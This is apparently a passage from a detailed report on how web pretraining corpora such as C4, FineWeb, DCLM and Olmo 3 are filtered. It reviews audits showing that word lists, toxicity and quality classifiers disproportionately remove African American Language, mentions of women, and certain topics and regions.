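A rule that removes a tenth of the text and raises the average from 2.0 to 2.1 has an efficiency of 1, while removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of 0. Staff looked at what each top-ranked rule would remove, sometimes changed its threshold or chose a lower-ranked rule, and stopped when further removal no longer seemed justified. The report gives no figure for when to stop, so even this method relied on judgement to decide how much to cut.

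A larger training budget also led Reflection to keep more data, as the experiments on training budgets would suggest. Keeping the top three of 20 quality tiers worked best in its smallest tests, and keeping the top six worked best in its largest. Beam's training run was far larger than any of these tests, so Reflection kept the top nine to be safe.

### How one team's choice becomes the next team's default

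The 0.65 cut-off that might exclude the choir post came to FineWeb from RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus. Penedo and colleagues took their first rules on repetition and quality from MassiveText, DeepMind's corpus for its model Gopher, and kept the original thresholds. They showed that the cut-off and these rules together improved their models, but that result doesn't show that 0.65 is better than 0.6. The DCLM team adopted RefinedWeb's rules because models trained on that corpus outscored those trained on three others. The Olmo 3 team followed DCLM's process closely, with small changes for quality and computational efficiency.

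Reflection tested MassiveText-style rules on its own collection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the rules at their usual thresholds would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its final web pages on mathematics, science and code, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. That is 13% of all the distinct text in Beam's corpus. Reflection therefore separated the technical pages early and wrote different rules for them. After removing near-copies, it kept 57% of the remaining text in science and engineering, 55% in mathematics and 39% in code, but only 14% in other English pages. Ordinary web pages probably include more spam, which would explain some of the gap. But Reflection built Beam for coding and reasoning, so it had a strong reason to look for losses among technical pages.

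Developers have long used Reddit votes to measure the quality of web pages. Penedo and colleagues describe how OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages that Reddit posts linked to. A post needed at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes, and OpenAI left out Wikipedia. Relying on Reddit votes gave OpenAI a huge number of human judgements without having to pay for them. But a page could be included only if a Reddit user had linked to it, and few local stories about ordinary people are posted on Reddit.

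Other developers made OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText with the same three-vote rule, and OpenAI used WebText in the reference set for GPT-3's quality classifier. The DCLM team tested pages linked from Reddit as a reference set and found them the weakest of those it tried, but then chose explanations that Reddit users had voted for. *Olmo 3* kept those explanations and added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. The Olmo team also uses UltraChat and WildChat in one of the benchmarks that guide its decisions during development, so its classifier favours pages that resemble part of that benchmark.

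A popular classifier can be a poor guide to what another team means by quality. Reflection chose a small set of clearly good and clearly bad pages, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. When a good page was paired with a bad one, DCLM's classifier ranked the good page higher 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's did so 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reflection chose the pages to expose such filters' mistakes, so the test is harsh. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was also trained to recognise teaching material, which a good page on a taboo subject may not contain.

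### How the crawl decides before any filter runs

Common Crawl also chooses which addresses to visit. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). But its main crawl engineer, quoted in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), calls the idea that it contains the entire web "absolutely not true" and its share of all addresses "very, very small".

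Harmonic centrality is a score that helps set the order of a crawler's visits. A million sites that can reach a page's host in three clicks add 333,333 points to the host's score, but only 200,000 if they need five clicks. A blog that no other site links to scores zero. Calculating the score takes little computation because it requires only a map of links, not the content of the pages.

Well-connected pages don't seem to be better training material, however. *DataComp-LM* reports a test of PageRank, a related score that counts links and gives more weight to those from important sites. The team divided its pages into five groups by PageRank and trained a model on each. These models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, while one trained on a random sample from all five groups scored 27.8. The test covered only pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so it doesn't show what is on the blogs that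 the crawler never reached. But it weakens any argument that a crawl order based on links is also a sound quality filter.

According to Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, Baack conducted in-depth interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer and studied the project's documentation and online discussions. Neither interviewee chose the threshold of 3 or the top 10%, and the main evidence about decisions like those is still what developers publish.

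A source can be too small to include even if its quality is high. The Olmo team considers a source for the main stage of training only if it could supply enough tokens to affect the model's abilities, according to *Olmo 3*. It reserves small but valuable sources for a later stage of 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the main stage's length. This is a sensible way to use staff time when a corpus has trillions of tokens, but it puts a local history society at a disadvantage however good its archive is.

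The same team gave a much fuller account of how it handled private information in PDFs, so readers who disagree with its rule can see what it is and challenge it. A conference paper and a bank statement can both contain a person's name and employer, so a filter based only on such details would remove both. The team instead asked, "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" People helped work out which types qualified, and two language models then applied the distinction. This step removed 4.9% of the remaining PDFs.

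### What published reasons leave out

Developers write their reports after making their choices, and can leave out failed attempts or give a respectable reason for a default they chose for convenience. Some are candid about surprises, as when Penedo and colleagues report that they expected removing copies across all their snapshots to help and found that it hardly did. But reports rarely record who argued for which option, and developers can use a benchmark table to justify a threshold they had already chosen for other reasons. When they give cost as the reason, we can't tell whether they lacked the money or preferred to spend it elsewhere.

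Reports on many well-known models say much less. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models to find out how developers kept harmful content out of the training text. They drew most of the reports from six public model rankings and searched the reports for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias".

The reports and interviews describe eight filtering strategies. Some developers used only established sources, as Google did when it trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Others gathered pages by a rule such as WebText's, or compared pages with a high-quality reference set. The remaining strategies were toxicity classifiers, word lists and similar rules, blocklists of web addresses, human involvement, and filtering under a company's own safety policy. Human involvement could include more than rating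 pages. For the corpus used to train the model Bloom, organisers held hackathons with language-technology communities to list sites to crawl.

These categories describe methods but not the reasons for choosing them. A team might use Wikipedia because it is clean, because it is easy to download or because other teams use it. Ten of the models in the survey fall under "not mentioned", including Claude, GPT-4, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The survey looked for the removal of harmful content, so a model could fall in this group even if its report explained other filters at length.

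Stranisci and Hardmeier also report that early developers paid little attention to harmful content. A later group documented its filters and sometimes released them, and Google made C4 available in both filtered and unfiltered form. More recent reports follow the standard documentation templates but give "very generic descriptions". Their example is the report on Google's Gemma, which covers filtering in a short passage about heuristics and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content. Readers can't tell from it which pages Google dropped or why.

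Stranisci and Hardmeier don't count reports by year, so the trend rests on their reading of them. The later reports on Olmo 3 and Beam both go against it, but their developers release models for anyone to download and have more reason to explain their choices. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found few attempts to stop filters from excluding groups that already face discrimination. They single out the team behind Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, for checking how its toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

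## Audits of whose language is removed

The Dolma team's dialect check was a small audit. In an audit of this kind, a researcher collects texts from different groups of writers, runs a filter over all of them and compares how much each group loses. If the filter removes a share r_A of group A's pages and r_B of group B's, and both groups started with the same number of pages, then

A's pages kept for every 100 of B's = 100 × (1 − r_A) / (1 − r_B).

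The coast-and-hills table used the same measure.

Auditors can easily run a filter, since many are free to download, but finding out who wrote a web page is much harder. Some researchers have used texts with a known place of origin, such as school newspapers, and looked up census data for the area. Others have used software that estimates a text's dialect from its words. Searching for names and group labels is simpler, but it identifies the people a text is about rather than the person who wrote it.

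### C4's list of banned words

C4's "bad words" list would exclude the choir post for a single swear word. The list was written to keep such words out of the suggestions a search engine shows as people type. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, some of which have been reclaimed by the people they insult.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with and without the list. The list removed about 8% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion), so the removed pages were, on average, more than three times as long as the pages that stayed. A rule that removes a page for a single listed word tends to remove longer pages. If one word in 20,000 is on the list and listed words occur at random, a page of n words survives with probability (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ, which is 97% for a 600-word post but only 61% for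 a 10,000-word interview.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch, but there were also clusters on medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

Dodge and colleagues labeled each page with its most likely dialect, using a detector that other researchers had built by matching the locations of 60 million tweets with census data on race and ethnicity. The detector estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of four varieties of English. These include African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety that many African Americans use, and White Mainstream English (WME), which people often call standard American English.

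| Label | Pages the list removed | Pages kept for every 100 WME pages, from equal starting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| AAL | 42% | 62 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 72 |
| Other | 7.2% | 99 |
| WME | 6.2% | 100 |

The evidence on sexual minorities is less direct. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated how strongly each one went together with removal:

PMI = log( P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ).

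PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is zero when pages containing a term are removed as often as other pages, and positive when they are removed more often. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", scored higher than words for race or ethnicity. These scores aren't removal rates, so we can't compare them with the dialect figures. When the researchers read a random sample of 50 documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual, and several of these dealt with same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was the kind of text the list was supposed to remove. But pornographic sites use the same words as people writing about their own lives, so filtering by word removes both. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using such lists on web text.

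### GPT-3's classifier and American school newspapers

A quality classifier is harder to inspect than a word list, so in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested one on texts whose origins they knew. They rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description. Like fastText, it works from words and short word sequences and gives a probability as its score. Their reference set was 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, the open copy of OpenAI's Reddit-based corpus, and they contrasted it with the same amount of ordinary Common Crawl text. The rebuilt classifier sorted 91.7% of its test material correctly.

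They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. For the 968 schools with enough data, they estimated how a school's average score varied with its size and surroundings, holding the other factors constant.

| Difference between two otherwise similar schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Urban share of the county's population 14 points higher | +1 point |
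| Share of local adults with a degree 17 points higher | +1 point |
| Local homes worth twice as much | +1 point |
| Four times as many students | +1 point |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is small, but they add up. For example, one school might be in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000. An equally large school might be in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $100,000. The urban school would be about 11 points ahead by these estimates.

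Even so, these factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample also isn't random, because it covers only schools that used one company's website template. Nor does the comparison control for subject matter, which strongly affects the classifier's scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, compared with those about food, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher and pieces about sport 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Rural papers might score lower partly because they publish more about school life and less about Washington. The cause makes little difference to the students whose articles are removed, but a developer would need to know it to fix the filter.

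Schools with more money may produce better newspapers, but Gururangan and colleagues had no independent ratings of the school articles to test this. They instead checked whether the classifier agreed with other judgements of quality. It gave similar scores to 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. On 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question affected the scores far more than the quality of the essay did. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 points above those on the baseline question, whatever mark they had earned. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than amateur fan fiction.

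None of these is a measure of how much a text helps to train a model, which a developer could reasonably care about more than prizes. But the results undercut the idea that the classifier measures good writing in general, which is the easiest defence of the gap between schools.

### How much African American Language the corpora contain

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect detector on 12 open corpora, taking samples from the largest. Dodge and colleagues had used the same detector. The table gives some of the results.

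| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool of Common Crawl text | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM's filtered corpus | 0.01% |
| The first RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Deas and colleagues contrast these figures with the roughly 10% of Americans who speak AAL. That comparison exaggerates the filters' effect, because many people who speak AAL at home write in WME, especially on a business website or in a news article. Nobody knows what share of English text on the web is in AAL before filtering.

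Comparing two versions of one corpus avoids this problem. Without its word list, C4 would have contained 0.11% AAL instead of 0.07%, which is still very little. Most of the scarcity must therefore come from the web itself or from C4's other rules, such as requiring 99% confidence that a page was in English and dropping lines that didn't end in punctuation.

The other useful pair is FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which is what remains of FineWeb after an educational classifier filters it. The AAL share fell about thirtyfold, so the classifier kept about one AAL page for every 30 it would have kept if it had treated them like the rest of FineWeb. On this rough calculation, the classifier reduced the AAL share far more than the list of banned words did, even though nobody designed it to screen out offensive language. It deliberately favours educational text over everyday language, and would reject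 a song lyric in any dialect. Because of this preference, Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline and not as one of the main corpora.

### What the dialect detector gets wrong

All these percentages depend on the detector, which makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues asked three native AAL speakers, all with some training in linguistics or language technology, to judge about a thousand of the C4 texts the detector had labelled as AAL.

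| Detector's probability that the text is AAL | Texts in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 23.0% |

The detector's accuracy fell as its confidence rose. It was trained on tweets and responds to single words, so abbreviations and rappers' names can raise a score. High-scoring texts included track lists, a line of search keywords listing artists' names, and computer code that was mostly hash signs. The annotators also found a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

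The corpora may therefore contain even less AAL than the table suggests, although the detector will have missed some. The removal rates are also harder to interpret, because if most pages in the "AAL" group are not AAL, a filter could remove 42% of the group without removing much AAL.

For the C4 list, there is evidence against that explanation. Annotators judged that genuine AAL made up a larger share of the flagged pages the list had removed than of those it had kept. The list must have removed genuine AAL at a higher rate than false alarms, so 42% may be too low. Deas and colleagues also used separate software to look for 17 grammatical features of AAL, and all 17 were rarer in the version of C4 filtered with the list. The largest drop was in sentences without a form of "be", such as "he running". This was the most common feature before filtering and much less common afterward, so the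 remaining AAL was also less typical of how people speak.

The list did remove a lot of text that AAL speakers might not miss. Annotators judged 48% of the AAL texts inappropriate for a language model to produce when the list was not applied, and 29% when it was. They agreed only slightly on this question, and not at all on whether a text reinforced stereotypes, so these percentages are rough.

### Sixteen filters on two dialects

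Deas and colleagues next compared how 16 automatic filters score the two dialects. They took 235,490 texts that the detector had rated at least 80% likely to be AAL from RedPajama-v2, and the same number that it had rated at least 80% likely to be WME. To put the filters on a common scale, they converted each score x into

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation,

with the sign set so that a higher z always means a better chance of staying in the corpus.

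Thirteen of the 16 filters gave WME the higher average, and the other three gave AAL the higher average. Nine of the 16 differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. At most three of those nine could favor AAL, so at least six filters scored WME significantly higher. With samples this large, a test can detect a gap of about a hundredth of a standard deviation, so a significant difference could still be tiny. However, a strict threshold can turn a modest gap in averages into a large gap in the share of text kept.

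There are two reasons to be cautious about the 13 out of 16. First, the experiment used only texts with a detector score of at least 80%, and annotators had found AAL features in about 30% of the C4 pages in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" sample was not AAL, and a quality filter should give a low score to a string of rappers' names. Second, the AAL texts were shorter, with an average length of 510 against 785. At the 9 points per doubling that Gururangan and colleagues measured, that difference alone would lower the AAL texts' scores from GPT-3's classifier by 5 or 6 points. Other classifiers may react differently to length, or may react to other features instead. Nait Saada and colleagues found that classifiers could pick up irrelevant features even when their reference set came directly from their target benchmarks.

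Two of the three filters that preferred AAL used Wikipedia as their reference set, although *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, predicts that a Wikipedia standard will mainly preserve standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal style. The filters may have preferred AAL because Wikipedia and the sample that the detector labelled as AAL both contain many lists of names and song titles. If so, the preference has little to do with dialect.

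The language and toxicity filters were among those that gave AAL lower scores, which fits older, more direct evidence. Toxicity filters learn from posts that people have labelled as offensive or harmless. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of such posts were up to twice as likely to call tweets in AAL offensive. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive, so part of the bias came from the labelling.

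Replacing human annotators with a large language model may not help. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models tested rated texts in AAL as less professional in tone than texts in standard American English, and rated the writers of the AAL texts as less educated. A small classifier that imitates such a model would probably rate texts the same way. However, the experiment didn't include ratings of educational value, which FineWeb-Edu's classifier imitates.

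### Where the missing dialect might come from

Deas and colleagues also ran the 16 filters on AAL from sources they chose themselves, which avoids the problem of the detector confusing dialect with track lists. They used 11,787 passages of recorded conversation, 10,000 hip hop and rap lyrics, and 50,000 tweets, though the tweets came from a collection that relies on the same method as the detector. Eleven filters favored conversation over both other sources, and 12 favored tweets over lyrics.

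Most of the filters favour the kind of AAL that is closest to everyday speech, but there is hardly any of it for them to keep, because few people publish transcripts of ordinary conversations. Between 12% and 15% of the AAL documents in the two versions of C4 share a run of eight tokens with published hip hop lyrics. The true share containing lyrics is probably higher, because the comparison missed lyrics with altered spellings. Annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a human, and others were from company accounts using the style to sell something.

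Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. Their evidence supports this for the C4 list, which accounts for only a small part of the shortage, but it is less clear whether the conclusion holds for a strict classifier like FineWeb-Edu's. Lowering a filter's threshold can't recover conversations that were never on the web, so a developer would have to collect them, with the speakers' consent.

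### Whom the removed sentences mention

After surveying developers' reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran an experiment on text about people. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl and found the names of people in them. They matched the names to Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, to look up each person's gender and origin. They classed people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as "post-colonial". They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions of people each one removed.

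| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
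| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The C4 list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men, and two of the toxicity classifiers had an even larger relative gap. Hatebase removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women, and Perspective removed almost no mentions of any group. Stranisci and Hardmeier's own figures are therefore more mixed than their statement that word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most.

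The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, and they removed far more overall. Women made up 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The C4 list would lower that to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText classifier would raise it to 24.7%. Using both would probably give women a larger share of mentions than they had in the raw text. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't regard this as compensation, because the quality classifiers do little to remove harmful text. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the other filters flagged.

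Some of the gender gap reflects pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, though it wasn't in the top five for Western women in the unfiltered text. Many people would want those pages removed, but other removals are plainly mistakes. The phrases that most often triggered Hatebase include "married to" and "of white", so an ordinary sentence from a biography can count as hate speech.

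The method covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, which has more men than women and more Westerners than others. The method also counts sentences, while C4 drops whole pages, so the list would actually remove more mentions than the table shows.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), looked for group labels as well as names. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, meaning people who are not transgender. Leaving out the unflagged sentences can create a gap by itself. Suppose the C4 list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about each group, and the other three filters flag 6 more sentences about transgender people and 21 more about cisgender people. The list will then have flagged 20 out of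 26 (77%) and 20 out of 41 (49%), almost exactly the published figures, even though it treats both groups the same. The real list may well be biased, since it contains a lot of sexual vocabulary, but measuring that bias would require the unflagged sentences.

They also examined whether the flagged sentences deserved removal. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one (a in the threshold rule) against the harm of removing it (b). The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases where the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure would probably be lower for flagged text in general. The students also agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Still, they applied the right test, and they balanced the two harms very differently from the filters.

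### From missing pages to a worse model

Dodge and colleagues describe poor performance on text from and about minorities as a "direct consequence" of removing such text. This prediction is reasonable, but none of these audits tested it by training one model with the removed pages and another without them. A model might learn a dialect well enough from the pages that remain, or from books and subtitles that never passed through the filter. Keeping everything could also do harm, since a model that learned AAL mostly from lyrics and company accounts might produce a caricature of it.

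Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang and tested how well existing models, each trained on a different mix of data, could predict them. Their measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Models whose mix included a general Common Crawl portion usually did better than those whose mix included FineWeb. All the models did worse on slang from Black and Latino communities than on slang without a particular ethnic origin. The mixes differ in their sources as well as their filters, so we can't attribute the differences to filtering alone.

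They also found that the models that showed the least bias against queer people on a standard test tended to be the worst at predicting queer slang. A developer who checked only for prejudice could therefore choose a corpus that had lost much of the community's language and consider it an improvement.

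## Audits of which topics, places and kinds of page are removed

Many websites have an "About" page on which the owners say who they are, what they do and where they live. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used these descriptions, instead of guessing writers' backgrounds from dialect, to find out whose pages ten common filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl archives of 2020 to 2023. For each site, they took the owner's details from the About page, then ran the filters on one other page chosen at random.

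Software grouped the About pages into 50 topics by vocabulary and classified three-quarters of the sites as belonging to organisations. A small neural model searched for statements such as "I am a designer" and found at least one occupation or other role for 78% of the individuals. A place-name tool found a country for 63% of the sites, and the country labels were 91% accurate in a hand check of 200 About pages.

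The ten filters were DeepMind's MassiveText rules, four quality classifiers with different reference sets, a perplexity filter that uses Wikipedia, and four language identification tools. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, although developers apply several in a row.

### Why shops and galleries fail text rules

The MassiveText rules removed 19% of pages from law sites and 47% from fashion sites. If both groups started with the same number of pages, 65 fashion pages would remain for every 100 law pages that remained. The table shows how often pages broke the three rules that mattered most, and a page can break more than one.

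| Topic of the site | Pages removed | Wrong length | Too repetitive | Too few common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 47% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Online shops | 40% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
| Art and galleries | 35% | 28% | 16% | 13% |
| Photography | 35% | 29% | 16% | 14% |
| Medicine | 21% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Law | 19% | 13% | 9% | 5% |

A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, including at least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". A shop page that reads "Linen dress, navy, sizes 8–18, machine washable, £45, add to basket" would fail because it is far too short and has only one of the eight words. If the shop lists 20 dresses on one page, the page is long enough, but it may fail for repetition because "machine washable" and "add to basket" each appear 20 times. A photographer's portfolio can fail because its only text is a few captions.

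When Lucy and colleagues read 20 random pages from heavily filtered topics, they found lists of product names and specifications, often from sites that relied on pictures. A text-only model could learn little from such pages, so the 47% figure overstates what the model loses. The loss is greater for knowledge that people mostly share through images, such as how a style of jewellery looks. The rules removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites and 16% from counsellors' sites.

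The rules also remove pages that developers would want. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe a corpus that the chip company NVIDIA built from Common Crawl. They found that a standard set of rules, combined with a perplexity filter, removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. When they exempted those highly rated pages from the rules, a model's score on the MMLU exam rose from 54.1% to 57.5%, and its average on other tests hardly changed. Those were educational pages, so we cannot infer from this result whether the lost fashion pages had any value.

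All ten filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. The MassiveText rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive.

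### English that language filters miss

Removal rates differed less between regions than between topics. The MassiveText rules removed 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia. If both regions started with the same number of pages, 93 East Asian pages would remain for every 100 Northern European ones. Part of that gap comes from subject matter, since 29% of the East Asian sites were about equipment and production, a topic the rules cut heavily in every region.

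Language identification produced larger gaps. One popular tool, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues examined paragraphs that such tools had labelled as non-English and found two causes. Some paragraphs were in English but full of local names for people, places and products. Others were in another language because the page's owner had mixed languages or supplied a translation. If a hotel in Osaka describes its rooms in English and then in Japanese, a tool that gives the whole page one score may remove both versions.

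Asian sites still got the lowest scores from all four language tools after the researchers allowed for topic, page length, type of owner and whether the country was mainly English-speaking. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP, so the tools do not simply favour rich countries. The true gaps are probably wider, because the researchers first discarded pages with an English score of 0.5 or less, the pages language filters are most likely to remove.

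Stranisci and colleagues studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Of those mentioning Central Americans, C4's list of banned words had flagged 99.3%, while Dolma's toxicity classifier had flagged 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because, like their figures on transgender people, they leave out sentences that no filter flagged. The regional samples are also small, with 9,975 sentences for 17 regions, so a batch of near-identical adult adverts could produce a rate like 99.3%.

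### How the reference set decides the subject

Lucy and colleagues compared the quality classifiers by looking at which pages each one placed in its top and bottom tenths. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to topic, 10% of the pages on every topic would fall in each of these groups.

| Reference set | Topics most often in the top tenth | Topics most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
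| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%), film (25%) | Cleaning and repair services (22%), homes (20%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News (32%), writing and books (20%) | Property sales (20%), homes (18%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News (28%), clubs (23%) | Blogs (21%), furniture and jewellery (20%) |
| GPT-3's mixture of Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | News (27%), film (24%) | Homes (21%), property sales (18%) |

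The same bias appears when pages are grouped by their authors' jobs. The classifier trained on Reddit links put 43% of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. With Wikipedia as the reference set, sopranos' pages scored very high and wedding planners' pages scored low. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower on average, and the difference was statistically significant.

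In occupations that a classifier already favoured, pages with more of the job's vocabulary scored higher, but in the lowest-scoring occupations they scored the same or lower. More detail about damp and roof joists, for example, would not make a home inspector's page more likely to enter the corpus.

Topic affected these classifiers' scores more than region or type of owner did, but different filters can treat the same topic differently. Galleries and art sites lost 35% of their pages to the MassiveText rules, yet the Wikipedia classifier put 21% of their pages in its top tenth. A pipeline that uses both might keep a gallery's long essay on a painter but remove most of its captioned pictures.

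### What FineWeb-Edu and DCLM do to the mix

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) examined the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, which are newer than those Lucy and colleagues tested. It used WebOrganizer, a tool that labels each page with one of 24 topics, such as health or travel, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or product page. To build the tool, the researchers had a model with 405 billion parameters label 80,000 pages, then trained classifiers with 140 million parameters to imitate its labelling. On pages where the large model was confident, the small classifiers matched its topic 93.5% of the time and its format 91.8%.

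The researchers labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens that rules and deduplication had already cleaned. Each quality classifier then selected the 30 billion tokens (15%) it scored highest. The table gives each category's share of the selection divided by its share of the whole corpus, so 2.0 means the classifier doubled the category's share.

| Topic or format | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
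| History | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Science and technology | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Health | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Religion | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Games | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Entertainment | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Fashion and beauty | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Academic writing | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Creative writing | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Comment sections | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Personal blogs | 0.7 | 1.1 |
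| Product pages | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Multiplying by 15% gives the share of text that survives. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 60% of the history text but only about 2% of the fashion text. DCLM's classifier changed the mix of topics less, but shifted the formats towards conversation and storytelling, as we might expect given its reference set of chatbot answers and Reddit explanations.

Both classifiers increased the share of religion in the data, but these figures are averages over the whole category. A classifier could keep a history of church music and still drop a bus driver's post about the local choir.

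### Replacing a filter with its own mix

A classifier that quadruples the share of history could improve a model by supplying more history, by choosing the better history pages, or both. Wettig and colleagues separated these effects with a substitution test:

1. Count how much of the classifier's selection falls into each topic and format.
2. Go back to the unfiltered corpus and draw pages at random until they match that mix.
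3. Train a model on those pages, and compare it with one trained on the classifier's own selection and one trained on pages drawn at random from the whole corpus.

In the second step the classifier has no say over individual pages. If a model trained on the random pages does almost as well, the classifier's benefit must come mainly from the mix. The share of the gain that the mix recovers is

(score with matched mix − score with random pages) / (score with classifier − score with random pages).

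The models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 29 billion tokens. The last column shows their perplexity on ordinary pages from the original corpus, where a lower number means better prediction.

| Training pages | Average of nine tests | Gain recovered | MMLU | Gain recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.6 | – | 30.3 | – | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's selection | 54.2 | – | 34.3 | – | 14.7 |
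| Random, with FineWeb-Edu's mix | 53.8 | 84% | 33.2 | 73% | 12.9 |
| DCLM's selection | 55.1 | – | 33.4 | – | 14.0 |
| Random, with DCLM's mix | 52.8 | 35% | 32.0 | 56% | 12.5 |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore largely selects for certain subjects and formats. A developer could get most of its average benefit by deciding how much science, history and academic writing to include, without scoring any page for educational value. The benefit of DCLM's classifier depends much more on which pages it selects within each category. Wettig and colleagues suggest that features the 24 topics and formats do not capture, such as misspellings and factual errors, may explain the difference.

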